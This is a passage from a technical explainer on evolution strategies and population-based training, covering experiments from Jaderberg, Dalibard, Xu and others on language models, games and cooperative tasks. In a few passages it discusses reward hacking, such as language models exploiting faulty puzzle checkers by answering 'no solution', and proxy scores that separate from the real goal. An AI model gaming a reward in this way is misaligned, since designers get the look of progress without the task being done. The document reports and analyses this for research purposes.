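So nearly all of the movement is noise. On a landscape with a constant slope, their formula puts at most about 8 billionths of the squared movement in a step along the slope. ES still raised the accuracy of Hoy and colleagues' model on Countdown from 20.5% to 75.1% after 100 steps, and GRPO reached 74.5%. The useful parts of the steps all point the same way and add up, while random movement in directions that don't matter does not lower accuracy on that task. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from a similar calculation that ES applied directly to language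 models is "ineffective and unstable", and that the search should be confined to a small set of useful directions, but the Countdown results do not support "ineffective".

Training with ES may worsen a model's performance on other tasks. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in a row, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. They describe ES with 100 steps per task as comparatively stable, but its Countdown accuracy, averaged over three runs, fell from 74.5% to 64.9% by the end, while GRPO's rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

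The model can forget other things without the cloud's objective favouring it, because *J* contains only the reward for the current task and has no term for changes to anything else the model knows. GRPO had no penalty for such changes in these experiments either, but it hardly moves the model in directions where the reward stays the same. By the formula, using 3,000 copies instead of 30 would cut the random drift by a factor of ten, and EGGROLL might make that many copies practical. Small populations can also hurt performance on the task itself. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on school maths problems. With 8 or 16 copies, its reward declined late in training, while with 32 or 64 it kept improving. For models three and six times as large, there was little difference between 16 copies and 64.

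### Is the noise large enough to matter?

A noise scale of 0.001 is small for each parameter, but the noise applies to every parameter at once, so in high dimensions almost all the copies lie at a distance of about *s*·√*d* from the centre. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient of *F* as models grow, provided that this distance shrinks towards zero. The distance was about 8 for the walking robots. For the language model of Hoy and colleagues, with *s* = 0.0015, it is about 95, slightly further than the centre itself travels in 100 steps.

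By that measure, ES on language models is far from plain gradient ascent. But the measure is rough, because the theorem describes a limit and assumes, among other things, that the length of the parameter vector does not grow with the model. It also doesn't account for how many directions are flat, and a large step in a flat direction changes nothing.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it measured the copies' scores. The experiments saved a model every 100 steps during training on Sudoku and Countdown, and made 300 copies of each saved model at several noise scales. Around the original model, the average score barely depended on the noise, so *J* and *F* were nearly equal. By step 100, however, more noise consistently meant lower scores. At *s* = 0.001, a value Qiu's team had also used, the copies were worse but the central model still improved.

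The averaging therefore visibly affects scores, at least once training is under way, but it may not affect which model the search produces. Copies score below their centre near the top of any hill, and on a quadratic hill this difference does not change where the search ends. The averaging changes the result only if ES avoids sharp solutions that another method would have accepted.

The humanoid test could be repeated with language models to find out. Researchers would add the same noise to models trained with ES and with GRPO that have the same accuracy, then compare how much accuracy each loses. They could also train with several noise scales while keeping the learning rate and the number of copies fixed, because in the published experiments the learning rate was usually half the noise scale, so the two changed together. Without such results, the case that averaging protects a language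 model from reward hacking rests on one task with short answers and an analogy with a walking robot.

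## Population-based training, 2017 to 2026: one score for learning, another for survival

Unlike the short-lived copies in evolution strategies, a member of a population-based training (PBT) run is a complete model that may learn for thousands or millions of steps before it copies another member. It learns from one score, while a second score determines whether it survives. Jaderberg and colleagues designed PBT for the common case in which the two scores differ.

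### The algorithm

A run starts like a random search. Each worker receives a model with its own random weights and its own hyperparameters, then repeats the same loop:

1. *Step.* The worker updates the weights by gradient descent on the training signal Q̂, using its current hyperparameters.
2. *Eval.* It measures Q, the score the designers care about.
3. *Ready.* It checks whether the model has trained long enough since its last change.
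4. *Exploit.* If so, it compares its score with the scores of other members. A weak member copies the weights and hyperparameters of a stronger one.
5. *Explore.* After copying, it alters the hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and goes back to training.

Gradient descent uses only Q̂. The program uses Q to determine which models copy which others, and when training ends, it returns the model with the highest Q to the designers.

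The copying rule and the training time between comparisons vary with the task. In one version, a member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. In another, a member picks a rival at random and copies it only if a statistical test on their last ten scores shows that the rival is better. The translation models trained for 2,000 steps between comparisons, and the game-playing agents for one to ten million steps. The workers read one another's scores and saved weights from shared storage, so no central program has to coordinate them.

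The experiments on generative adversarial networks show the split between the two scores clearly. These systems pair a network that generates images with another that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained to fool the other network, but researchers usually judge its images by the Inception score, which uses an image classifier to rate how recognisable and varied they are. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 45 pairs on the usual signal and used an Inception score to decide which pairs to copy. The best pair reached 6.89, against 6.45 for the best of 45 separate runs with a hand-designed learning-rate schedule. The reported scores came from a different classifier than the one used for copying, because the population might otherwise have adapted to the quirks of the test.

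PBT also beat random search on 15 three-dimensional game levels, where the best of 40 agents averaged 106% of human performance with PBT and 93% with random search. On four Atari games, with 80 agents, PBT reached 181% and random search 147%. But with only ten agents, PBT did worse than random search on two of the four games.

### Two members with half a task each

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem small enough to work by hand. A model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its true score is

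Q = 1.2 − (*a*² + *b*²)

The best model has *a* = *b* = 0 and scores 1.2. The members cannot train on Q, only on

Q̂ = 1.2 − (*h*₁*a*² + *h*₂*b*²)

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are hyperparameters. There are two members, and both start at (0.9, 0.9), where Q is −0.42. The first has the settings (1, 0), so its training shrinks *a* and leaves *b* alone. The second has (0, 1) and can only shrink *b*.

If they train separately, the first member ends at (0, 0.9). Its training signal is 1.2, the maximum, but its true score is 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The second member ends at (0.9, 0) with the same true score. More training cannot raise the true score of either member.

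Suppose four training steps halve the parameter a member is working on. After every four steps, the weaker member copies the stronger member's *a* and *b* but keeps its own settings.

| Training steps | Best Q, separate runs | Best Q, with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 1.10 |

After four steps the two members have equal scores, at (0.45, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.45). If the second then copies the first, it moves to (0.45, 0.9), and its next four steps halve *b*, which takes it to (0.45, 0.45) and a score of 0.80. Meanwhile, the first member halves *a* again, which raises its score much less, so it then copies the second. If they continue this way, the score approaches 1.2.

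Neither member ever trains on Q. The gradient steps train one member to shrink *a* and the other to shrink *b*. Q determines the order in which these pieces of training occur in the final model's history, and that is enough to bring the model to the maximum of Q.

Changing the settings matters too. If the second member had copied the first one's parameters and settings and left the settings unchanged, both could have shrunk only *a* and would have stopped at 0.39. In the original experiment, the weaker member copied the better one's solution every four steps and then slightly changed the direction of its updates, and the population reached the optimum. When the researchers switched off one part of the method at a time, they found that copying accounted for most of the gain.

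### Weights, settings or both?

Real training runs depend on both parts. Jaderberg and colleagues let populations of 20 agents on four of the game levels copy only hyperparameters, only weights, or both. The scores are percentages of human performance.

| Level | Random search | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
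| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Full PBT beat random search on all four levels. Copying only weights beat random search on two levels, and copying only hyperparameters beat it on one. Copying hyperparameters alone probably works poorly because they suited the stronger model at its stage of training, and the weaker model is at a different stage. The comparison covers only four levels and gives no measure of spread, so the individual figures are somewhat uncertain.

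A separate test on the game levels supports the same conclusion. It used the hyperparameters that PBT had reached by the end of training as fixed settings for new runs. These runs did worse than PBT, so PBT's advantage came partly from changing the settings during training.

Copying reduces diversity. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the family trees of two populations and found that all the final members of each descended from a single starting model. The number of surviving founders can fall but never rise, because a member that copies another replaces its own ancestry with one already in the population. In the three-task example, copying turns population B into population A. PBT suits designers who want one good model, and Q, as Jaderberg and colleagues defined it, includes no reward for being different.

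### A theory of two speeds

Borghi and colleagues modeled this process mathematically. In their model, each member has weights θ and settings *h*. Between copying rounds, it lowers a loss *L*(θ, *h*) by noisy gradient descent. In a copying round, it picks another member to copy with probability proportional to e^*F*, where *F*(θ, *h*) is that member's fitness, and then adds random noise to the settings. A member whose fitness is one unit higher is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be copied.

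They then replace the individual members with a density *f*(*t*, θ, *h*), the share of the population that has weights θ and settings *h* at time *t*. For a very large population, the density follows the equation

∂*f*/∂*t* = *T*[*f*] + *E*[*f*]

*T* describes learning, and only it contains the loss. It moves the density towards weights with a lower loss and spreads it out a little because gradient descent is noisy, but it doesn't change the settings. *E* describes copying and is the only place fitness appears. It increases the density where fitness is high, reduces it elsewhere and spreads it across nearby settings.

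Borghi and colleagues prove that a randomly evolving population approaches this equation as the number of members grows and the time between copying opportunities shrinks. They assume that gradient noise is equally strong in all directions, that neither *L* nor *F* changes too steeply, and that *F* is bounded. Under these conditions, the effects of chance on individual members average out, so the course of the whole population is predictable.

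The equation becomes simpler if learning is much faster than copying. The weights then settle into a stable distribution μ(θ|*h*) for each setting *h* before the next round, and only the settings still evolve. Selection acts on what Borghi's team call the *effective fitness* of a setting:

*F̄*(*h*) = log ∫ e^*F*(θ, *h*) μ(θ|*h*) dθ

A setting's effective fitness is a kind of average over the models it produces, with the best models counting for more. Suppose one setting always produces models with a fitness of 1, and another produces models with a fitness of 0 or 2, equally often. The ordinary average is 1 for both. The effective fitness is 1 for the first setting and log((1 + e²)/2) ≈ 1.43 for the second, because the models at 2 gain more copies than the models at 0 lose. PBT with this copying rule therefore favors settings whose results vary, as long as some are good.

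If learning has little noise, *F̄*(*h*) is close to the fitness of the single model that minimises the loss under *h*. PBT then solves a two-level problem, in which each member optimises its weights under its own loss and copying favours the loss whose best weights have the highest fitness. No member follows the slope of *F̄*. With small mutations and gentle selection, a setting's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its effective fitness minus the population's average, as in the replicator equation that biologists use for natural selection. Mutation slowly spreads the population to nearby settings.

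### When the average setting converges

Borghi and colleagues also show when the population's average setting, *m*, approaches the best one, *h*\*. Their bound is

|*m*(*t*) − *h*\*|² ≤ e^(−*t*) · |*m*(0) − *h*\*|² + (1 − e^(−*t*)) · tol/2

where tol is the error the designers will accept. One unit of time is the time in which a member can expect to make one copy. If the average starts at a distance of 1 from the best setting and the designers accept a squared error of 0.02, about 4.6 units are enough.

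The theorem's conditions are fairly strict. There must be exactly one best setting, effective fitness must fall off in a controlled way around it, and no distant setting may be nearly as fit. The starting population must include settings arbitrarily close to the best one, and selection must be strong enough. The theorem concerns the population's average setting, and mutation keeps individual members scattered around that average. If two settings were equally good, the average might lie between them, at a setting that performs badly.

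In a small experiment, Borghi's team used the same fitness as in the toy problem, 1.2 − (*a*² + *b*²), but gave each member a loss with its minimum at (*h*, *h*) instead of (0, 0). The population had 100 members and copied every 50 steps. The median fitness rose after each copying round, then fell until the next one while the members' loss kept improving. Between rounds, learning mostly worked against the selection criterion. For example, if a member copies a perfect model at (0, 0) and its *h* mutates from 0 to 0.1, training pulls the model towards (0.1, 0.1), where its fitness is 1.18 instead of 1.2.

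They also trained 500 small networks to balance a pole on a moving cart. Selecting networks by their average reward over several recent episodes gave faster and steadier progress than using fewer episodes. Averaging reduces the effect of luck on the score, but the score still measures only what the network can do now.

### Why PBT cuts the learning rate too early

In the fast-learning limit, the weights settle before each comparison. But large networks are usually still improving when PBT compares them, so the member with the best score at that moment may not be the best at the end of training.

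The learning rate is the clearest case. With a high learning rate, a network can move far through the space of possible weights, but it keeps overshooting any good region it finds. Cutting the rate lets it settle, and its score rises almost at once. Good hand-tuned schedules keep the rate high for much of training and cut it later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) showed that PBT starts cutting it near the beginning. A member that happens to lower its rate does well at the next comparison, weaker members copy the lower rate, and soon no member still trains at a high one.

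They measured the damage on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with 50 workers per run and five runs per method. The best network from PBT reached a validation accuracy of 75.78%, while a random search that varied only the overall scale of a hand-tuned schedule reached 80.49%. When they trained new networks from scratch with the schedules they had found, PBT's schedules gave 71.69% on the test set, compared with 76.60% for the hand-tuned ones.

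Unlike in the toy problem, where the training signal ignored half of the task, PBT here selected on validation accuracy and still finished almost five points behind on that measure. The designers wanted high accuracy at the end of training, but PBT selected members by their accuracy at each comparison along the way, so measuring the right quantity too early could still select the wrong members.

### Two remedies

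Dalibard and Jaderberg proposed FIRE PBT, which divides the workers into several groups. The first group runs ordinary PBT and selects on current accuracy. Each of the other groups is meant to supply good starting weights to the group before it, so its members need a different fitness score.

Extra workers called evaluators provide that score. For example, an evaluator copies the weights of a member in the second group and the hyperparameters of the best member in the first. It trains with this combination and records its accuracy over time. To compare two of these accuracy curves, the program starts from the point where each reached about the same accuracy and checks which rose higher over the same number of steps. The member whose weights led to the faster rise gets the higher fitness. If an evaluator clearly outperforms the first-group member whose hyperparameters it copied, that member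 copies the evaluator's weights.

A network in the first group can therefore have started in the last group at a high learning rate and passed through lower rates. Survival in the second group now depends on whether a member's weights turn into a good network under another member's settings, rather than on having the best current accuracy.

With 50 workers, 18 of which only evaluated other workers, FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.51% accuracy on the ImageNet test set. With 22 workers they reached 76.04%. Both results are well above PBT's 71.69%, but the better one is only about the same as the 76.60% from a schedule that people had already found by hand. On two simulated walking tasks, with three runs per method, FIRE PBT also learned faster and reached higher final scores than PBT and random search.

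The method assumes, as Dalibard and Jaderberg state openly, that if two networks perform about equally and train with similar settings, the one that improves faster will end up better. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, consider this assumption too strong. A network that improves quickly may stop improving early. They argue that the best guide to long-term performance is to train for a long time and look at the result.

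MF-PBT, a version of population-based training, divides 32 agents into four groups of eight. All the groups use the same fitness, but they copy at different intervals. The fastest group copies every million steps of experience and the slowest every 50 million, so the slowest copies only about 20 times in a billion-step run. The fast groups adapt quickly, while the slow groups give the effects of a setting more time to appear.

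Agents can also copy from other groups, but what they may copy depends on which group is faster. If an agent in a fast group falls behind one in a slower group, it may copy both the weights and the hyperparameters, because its own group has probably been greedy. If an agent in a slow group falls behind one in a faster group, it may copy only the weights. It takes its hyperparameters from the best agent in its own group, which keeps a learning rate that was cut too early from spreading to the slow groups.

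Doulazmi and colleagues distinguish two ways frequent copying can go wrong. The hyperparameters can collapse, as the learning rate does, or the agents can become too similar to escape from a poor solution. They found that this loss of diversity can make PBT fail even when it tunes no hyperparameters. On simulated control tasks, with seven random seeds, MF-PBT performed better than earlier PBT methods during training and reached higher long-term rewards. It helped even when all agents had fixed, identical hyperparameters, because reinforcement learning depends heavily on luck and copying spreads the results of lucky runs.

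When an agent finds a good strategy by luck during training, the strategy is stored in its weights, so other agents gain by copying it. But an agent that scores well only because it was evaluated on ten easy episodes has nothing worth copying. Such misleading scores are a bigger problem for language models, because evaluating them well takes a long time.

### PBT for language models

In Xu and colleagues' version, Population-Based Post-Training (PBPT), members learn by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and a validation score determines which members are copied. The validation set for the logic puzzles had 229 items, and each member answered each item twice. At an accuracy of about 77%, chance alone gives such a score a standard deviation of up to about two percentage points.

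PBPT therefore replaces members much more cautiously than the original PBT. It can replace a member only if that member is in the bottom quarter (the bottom two of eight) and trails the best score by more than 5% of that score or one standard deviation of the population's scores, whichever is larger. If the best member scores 80%, a member in the bottom quarter copies another only when it is more than four points behind. If it is between 1.6 and four points behind, it usually keeps its weights and changes only its hyperparameters. Otherwise it carries on as before.

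The comparison also has to be fair in computing time. Hyperparameters affect how long a training step takes, so one member may make far more steps in ten hours than another. Members can also start late or pause, so comparing their latest versions would favour those that had used the most computing time. PBPT compares a member that has run for ten hours with the latest version of each other member from its own first ten hours of running.

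A member that has to copy takes the weights of a model drawn at random from the top 30% of its peers and up to ten older saved versions that match or beat the current best. For each hyperparameter, it keeps its own value or takes the other model's with equal probability, and then some of the values mutate. The saved versions are useful because reinforcement learning can make a language model collapse, and further training may not restore it.

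In the puzzle experiment, Xu and colleagues also trained eight members that copied one another but never changed their settings. The table compares their test accuracy in the last fifth of training with that of the independent runs and full PBPT, from both the tuned start and the deliberately poor one.

| Start | Method | Average | Best on validation | Worst on validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Independent runs | 75.40% | 78.00% | 73.03% |
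| Tuned | Copying only | 77.73% | 77.76% | 77.54% |
| Tuned | PBPT | 77.59% | 78.12% | 77.03% |
| Poor | Independent runs | 40.87% | 45.86% | 26.70% |
| Poor | Copying only | 70.07% | 70.47% | 69.68% |
| Poor | PBPT | 76.40% | 76.74% | 75.79% |

From the tuned start, PBPT raised the average much more than it raised the best member, because copying brought the weak members up to the level of the strong ones but did little for the strong ones. Changing the settings added nothing to the average.

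From the poor start, PBPT gained 35.5 points on average, and copying alone gained 29.2. The members that only copied all kept the same poor settings, so their gain came from replacing models that had got worse with models or saved versions that had not. Copying produced most of the gain, as in the toy problem, but here changing the settings added about six points.

### Does the best member improve?

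PBPT's effect on the best member varies between tasks. On Nemotron, a mixture of science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks, the average score rose from 49.28% with independent runs to 60.57% with PBPT, and the best-validated member's score rose from 56.81% to 62.03%. But Xu's team also trained eight independent models with varied initial settings, in effect a small random search. These models averaged only 45.89%, yet their best-validated member scored 60.01%. PBPT therefore beat this search by almost 15 points on average, but by only two points on the best-validated member, the score that matters to someone who wants a single model.

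PBPT's results were less favourable on AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. On the harder test set, PBPT raised the average score from 56.83% to 63.18%, but the member with the highest validation score reached 64.24%, compared with 68.35% for the independent run chosen the same way. The PBPT member with the lowest validation score did better than the one with the highest, scoring 67.15%. The validation set has only 55 tasks, and its ranking was evidently a poor guide to the harder test, so the designers could not tell which member to use.

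The comparisons also leave open whether PBPT is greedy in the way that Dalibard and Jaderberg found PBT to be. In the main puzzle run, the learning rate rose and then fell, which looks more like a sensible schedule than an immediate cut. But the independent runs kept a constant learning rate. PBT lost to a hand-tuned schedule on ImageNet, and Xu's team did not compare PBPT with one.

To test whether PBPT had simply found better fixed settings, the researchers combined the population's final hyperparameters on Nemotron into one configuration and trained eight new models with it. These models did better than the original independent runs but worse than PBPT. A second full PBPT run with a different random seed averaged 59.76%, close to the first, so the gain on this benchmark is probably not due to chance.

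### A higher score with the same weights

One hyperparameter that PBPT can change is the evaluation *temperature*. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. A low temperature makes it pick the most likely word more often, which can raise accuracy on tasks with one right answer. During training, all members generated their answers at a temperature of 1, so changing the evaluation temperature had no direct effect on what they learned. It could still raise a member's validation score and help it survive, even if its weights hadn't changed. In the run from the poor start, the evaluation temperature fell from 0.1 to a median of about 0.06.

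The improvement is real for users if the designers deliver the model together with its temperature, but part of it disappears if users receive only the weights and choose their own temperature. Changing the temperature also makes the comparison with independent runs less fair, because those runs kept their original evaluation temperature.

To check how much this mattered, Xu and colleagues ran PBPT with a fixed evaluation temperature. On Nemotron, the average was 58.60%, two points below full PBPT but more than nine points above the independent runs. On AppWorld, they also fixed the permitted length of each response. The average fell by two points on the easier test set, about a quarter of PBPT's gain over the independent runs, and by almost three points on the harder set, nearly half of the gain. On the puzzles, the members that copied without changing any settings kept the same temperature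 throughout, and from the tuned start they did as well as full PBPT. Most of the gain on Nemotron, and the gain on the puzzles from the tuned start, therefore did not depend on changes in temperature. On AppWorld, changes in the evaluation settings may have contributed much more.

### When both scores contain the same mistake

A separate selection score can protect designers from a flawed training signal. On AppWorld, the training reward was the share of checks that an attempt passed, while the fitness counted only attempts that passed every check. An agent that always passed three checks out of four would get a training reward of 0.75 but a fitness of zero, so it would soon have to copy a member that finished its tasks.

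This protection works only if the two scores have different errors. On the puzzles, the same checking program produced both the training reward and the validation score. Before their experiments, Xu and colleagues found and corrected several errors in the original benchmark. In one family of sliding puzzles, about half of the boards had no solution, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the points. In two arithmetic puzzles, the checker accepted operations that the rules did not allow. If these errors had remained, a member that learned to exploit them would have received a higher reward and a higher fitness, and the other members would have copied it.

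PBPT can also alter what its members train on. In the puzzle experiments, each member had its own weights for how often to practise each of the 35 puzzle families. The weights all started at 1 and could mutate. By the end of the run from the poor start, the middle 80% of them ranged from 0.14 to 5.28, so some members practised certain families dozens of times as often as others. Validation covered the full range of puzzles, so a member with an unusual training mix survived only if it did well across that range. The reward for solving a puzzle stayed the same for every member, whereas DeepMind had let populations evolve their rewards in 2018.

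## Capture the Flag and evolved rewards, 2018 to 2019: members given goals of their own

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each member had its own table of values for game events, and selection could change those values. *Science* published the final version in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

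### One result after 4,500 actions

Two teams of two players each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. A player can tag an opponent, who then drops any flag they are carrying and restarts from their base. A capture counts only while the player's own flag is at its base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen, played on randomly generated maps and chose 15 actions per second, or 4,500 per game.

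The designers wanted agents that win with any teammate and against any opponent. But one win or loss at the end of the game gives almost no information about which of the 4,500 actions helped, and an agent trained only on that result learned nothing.

Quake also keeps a running score. A player gets 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who carries the flag, and 1 each for picking up the enemy flag, returning their own or tagging any other opponent. Players lose no points when the other team captures a flag.

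An agent that trains on these points can earn more from a defeat than from a victory. If it picks up the flag six times, captures it once and tags ten opponents who carry no flag, it earns 6 + 6 + 10 = 22 points, even if its team loses 2–1. If it picks up the flag once, captures it, tags three such opponents and wins 1–0, it earns only 1 + 6 + 3 = 10. If the agent lost 7 points for every capture by the other team, the defeat would earn 8 points, less than the victory. A designer could look for a good penalty by hand, but Jaderberg's team left the search to PBT.

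### The inner and outer loops

Each member *p* had a table *w*ₚ with a value for each of 13 game events. Its training signal was the expected discounted sum of those values:

*J*_inner = E[ Σ γᵗ · *w*ₚ(event at step *t*) ]

Selection used a different quantity:

*J*_outer = probability that the member's team wins

Reinforcement learning changed a member's policy to raise *J*_inner, with the table held fixed. PBT changed the tables, along with the learning rate and other hyperparameters, to raise *J*_outer. The designers fixed only the sign of each value in the tables, positive for events that help the team and negative for events that hurt it. The initial sizes were random, between 0.1 and 10. Mutation only rescaled the values, so it could never turn a penalty into a reward.

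The population had 30 members. For each training game, the program picked one at random and then drew three more, favouring members of similar skill. If *P* is the first member's estimated chance of beating a candidate, the candidate's weight in the draw was proportional to

exp( −(*P* − 0.5)² / (2σ²) ), with σ = 1/6

A candidate whom the first member would beat 90% of the time was about 18 times less likely to join the game than one of equal strength. The program then split the four into two teams at random.

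The results fed into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. From time to time the program took two members and estimated how a team of two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. The estimate treats a team's strength as the sum of its players' ratings, so it ignores how well two particular members work together. Jaderberg and colleagues set the threshold for copying at a 70% win probability, which presumably means that the weaker member copied the stronger one once the stronger one's chance of winning exceeded 70%. The weaker member took over the policy, the reward table and the hyperparameters. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the member played at least 1,000 games before its settings could change again.

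The two objectives also cover different time spans. The discount factor γ was 0.99 per step. At 15 steps per second, an event half a minute away counts for about 1% of its value (0.99⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.01), and at the start of a game, the final result counts for almost nothing. Selection used only the results of complete games, so PBT had to find rewards that would lead to wins even if members learned to pursue them only over the next few seconds.

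Early in training, the members' reward tables gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Members waited in the enemy base early in training. Midway through, they often followed a teammate, but they later mostly stopped doing so. Towards the end, they returned to defending their home base as the penalty for opposing captures grew.

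### Results against people and against fixed rewards

Synced (2019) reported that after about 450,000 games each, the agents had an Elo rating of 1600, compared with 1300 for strong human players and 1050 for average ones. In a tournament with 40 people, human pairs captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than agent pairs.

Some of that lead came from reflexes. The agents hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48% for humans, and reacted in about half the time. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test in which the agents saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong players still won only 21% of games against them.

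Two professional games testers had more success on a single complex map. After six hours they had worked out which routes a pair of agents usually took, and they won consistently by avoiding them. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of games, even after twelve hours of practice. The agents' high win rate therefore held against opponents who played the way the population did or who had no chance to study one map. PBT had never selected for winning against other kinds of opponents.

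The best way to find out how much the evolved rewards contributed is to compare two populations with the same network, matchmaking and copying, one using Quake's points and the other using evolved reward tables. Jaderberg and colleagues tested both on *fetch*, Capture the Flag without opponents.

| Training | Reward | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Quake's points | 9 |
| PBT | Quake's points | 14 |
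| PBT | evolved | 23 |
| PBT, with a network that works at two speeds | evolved | 37 |

Evolved rewards added nine flags, and the more elaborate network added another 14. Quake's own scripted bots also collected 14. The nine-flag gain is fairly good evidence that the evolved tables helped, though fetch measures navigation and cooperation between teammates but not defence. No ablation trained a population from scratch on the final tables, so it isn't clear whether the gain came from better values or from values that changed as the members improved.

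### Football players that learn to pass

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), another DeepMind group, applied the idea to simulated football in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*. They trained 32 agents to play two against two, with teammates and opponents drawn at random. A match ended with the first goal or after 45 seconds. Fitness was again measured by Elo rating, and a member copied a randomly chosen rival if its expected win rate against that rival was below 47%.

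Each member's reward had four parts: a reward for scoring, a penalty for conceding, a reward for running towards the ball, and a reward for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. Nothing in it rewarded a pass. PBT adjusted the weight of each part, and in one version of the system it also adjusted a separate discount factor for each:

*J* = E[ Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ · *r*ⱼ(*t*) ]

Here αⱼ is the weight of part *j*, and the discount factor γⱼ determines how far ahead the member looks when valuing that part. With a single discount factor, a member would have had to plan equally far ahead for scoring a goal and for taking its next step towards the ball.

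Selection quickly reduced the weight on running towards the ball and lowered its discount factor until it covered only the short term. The horizon grew longer for scoring goals and moving the ball forward. The penalty for conceding fell towards zero early in training and rose again near the end, so the members learned to attack first and defend later.

At first all players chased the ball, which the running reward encouraged. Later they spread out and passed. Liu and colleagues tested passing in a scene where a player has the ball, two opponents stand in front and a teammate waits to one side. In 100 attempts, an early version of one agent made 0 successful passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other, and opponents intercepted 100 and 90 times. After sixteen times as much training, it made 76 and 56 passes, with 24 and 27 interceptions.

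The study does not show how much of this was due to the evolving weights, because every agent with the extra rewards also had weights that could evolve. The agent with separate discount factors learned faster and came first in a tournament among the trained populations, but against three outside teams it ended up behind a similar agent with a single discount factor. Those three teams beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a member's Elo depended on who else was in the population.

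### Apples, and who should clean the river

In both games, a member whose team wins has done well by its own fitness and the designers' standard. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) instead uses games in which a member can raise its own score by lowering everyone else's.

In both games, five players pick apples worth one point each. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns no points. In *Harvest*, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who strip the trees too quickly ruin the harvest for everyone.

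Made-up numbers for Cleanup illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a player who cleans gives up 10 apples but lets each of the five players, including itself, pick 5 more. The group gains 25 − 10 = 15 apples, but the cleaner loses 5. A player who wants only its own apples therefore does better by not cleaning, whatever the others do, even though each player would get 15 more apples if all five cleaned than if none did.

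Wang and colleagues gave members a private reward on top of the apples. A small neural network, the *reward network*, received a running average of how many points each player had recently earned and turned it into a bonus or a penalty:

total reward = own points + *u*(recent points of all five players)

In the example, if *u* gives *k* points for every apple another player picks, cleaning changes the cleaner's total reward by −5 + 20*k*, which is positive when *k* is above 0.25. With *k* = 1, the member would learn from the group's total, the fully aligned payoff in Wolpert and Tumer's terms.

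The population had 50 members. Fitness counted only the points earned in the game, not the private bonus, so a reward network could not survive selection just by producing large bonuses. The researchers then varied whose points counted toward fitness and who played with whom. They reported the baseline's final scores as numbers and plotted the other results as curves.

| Private reward | Players in each game | Selection of the reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
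|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | random | none | 0 | 400 |
| None | grouped by cooperativeness | none | same as baseline | same as baseline |
| One per member | random | member's own points | same as baseline | somewhat better |
| One per member | grouped by cooperativeness | member's own points | very high | very high |
| One shared by all five | random | group's total points | very high | very high |

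With individual selection and random partners, a reward network that leads its member to clean dies out, because in the example that member loses 5 apples by cleaning. Grouping solves this by matching cleaners with each other, so each gains 15. But grouping did not help members without a private reward, probably because a member that learns only from its own apples stops cleaning regardless of its partners, leaving no cleaners for selection to favour.

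The last row comes closest to group selection. For each game, the program drew one reward network from a separate population and gave it to all five players. It then scored that network on the group's total points, but still selected each player's policy on that player's own points. This method did as well as grouping and as well as an earlier hand-designed reward meant to discourage inequality, without anyone having to measure how cooperative a player was.

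This design combined shared reward networks with group scoring, and no run used only one of them. The arithmetic suggests that sharing accounts for most of their combined effect. If all five players use the same reward network, their average score is exactly a fifth of the group's total, so over many games, scoring individual players would rank shared networks the same way as scoring the group. A network cannot gain by making one player exploit the others, because the others use it too.

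The evolved networks also differed between games. In Cleanup it was apparently enough to reward members when others got apples. In Harvest the network's two main weights had opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way to stop others from taking too much. They qualify the comparison with biology, since groups in standard theories of multi-level selection keep their members for some time, while here the policies changed reward networks from game to game. The players also had perfect information about one another's scores, which members of real groups seldom have.

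### Is the private reward a tool or a goal?

On one reading, winning is the only objective in the Capture the Flag system, and the private rewards are just a means to it, like the learning rate. The reward tables changed whenever a change won more games, which supports this reading. The weight on picking up flags fell while members could still pick them up, and the private reward alone cannot explain that. Predicting the tables after another 100,000 games requires knowing what wins games.

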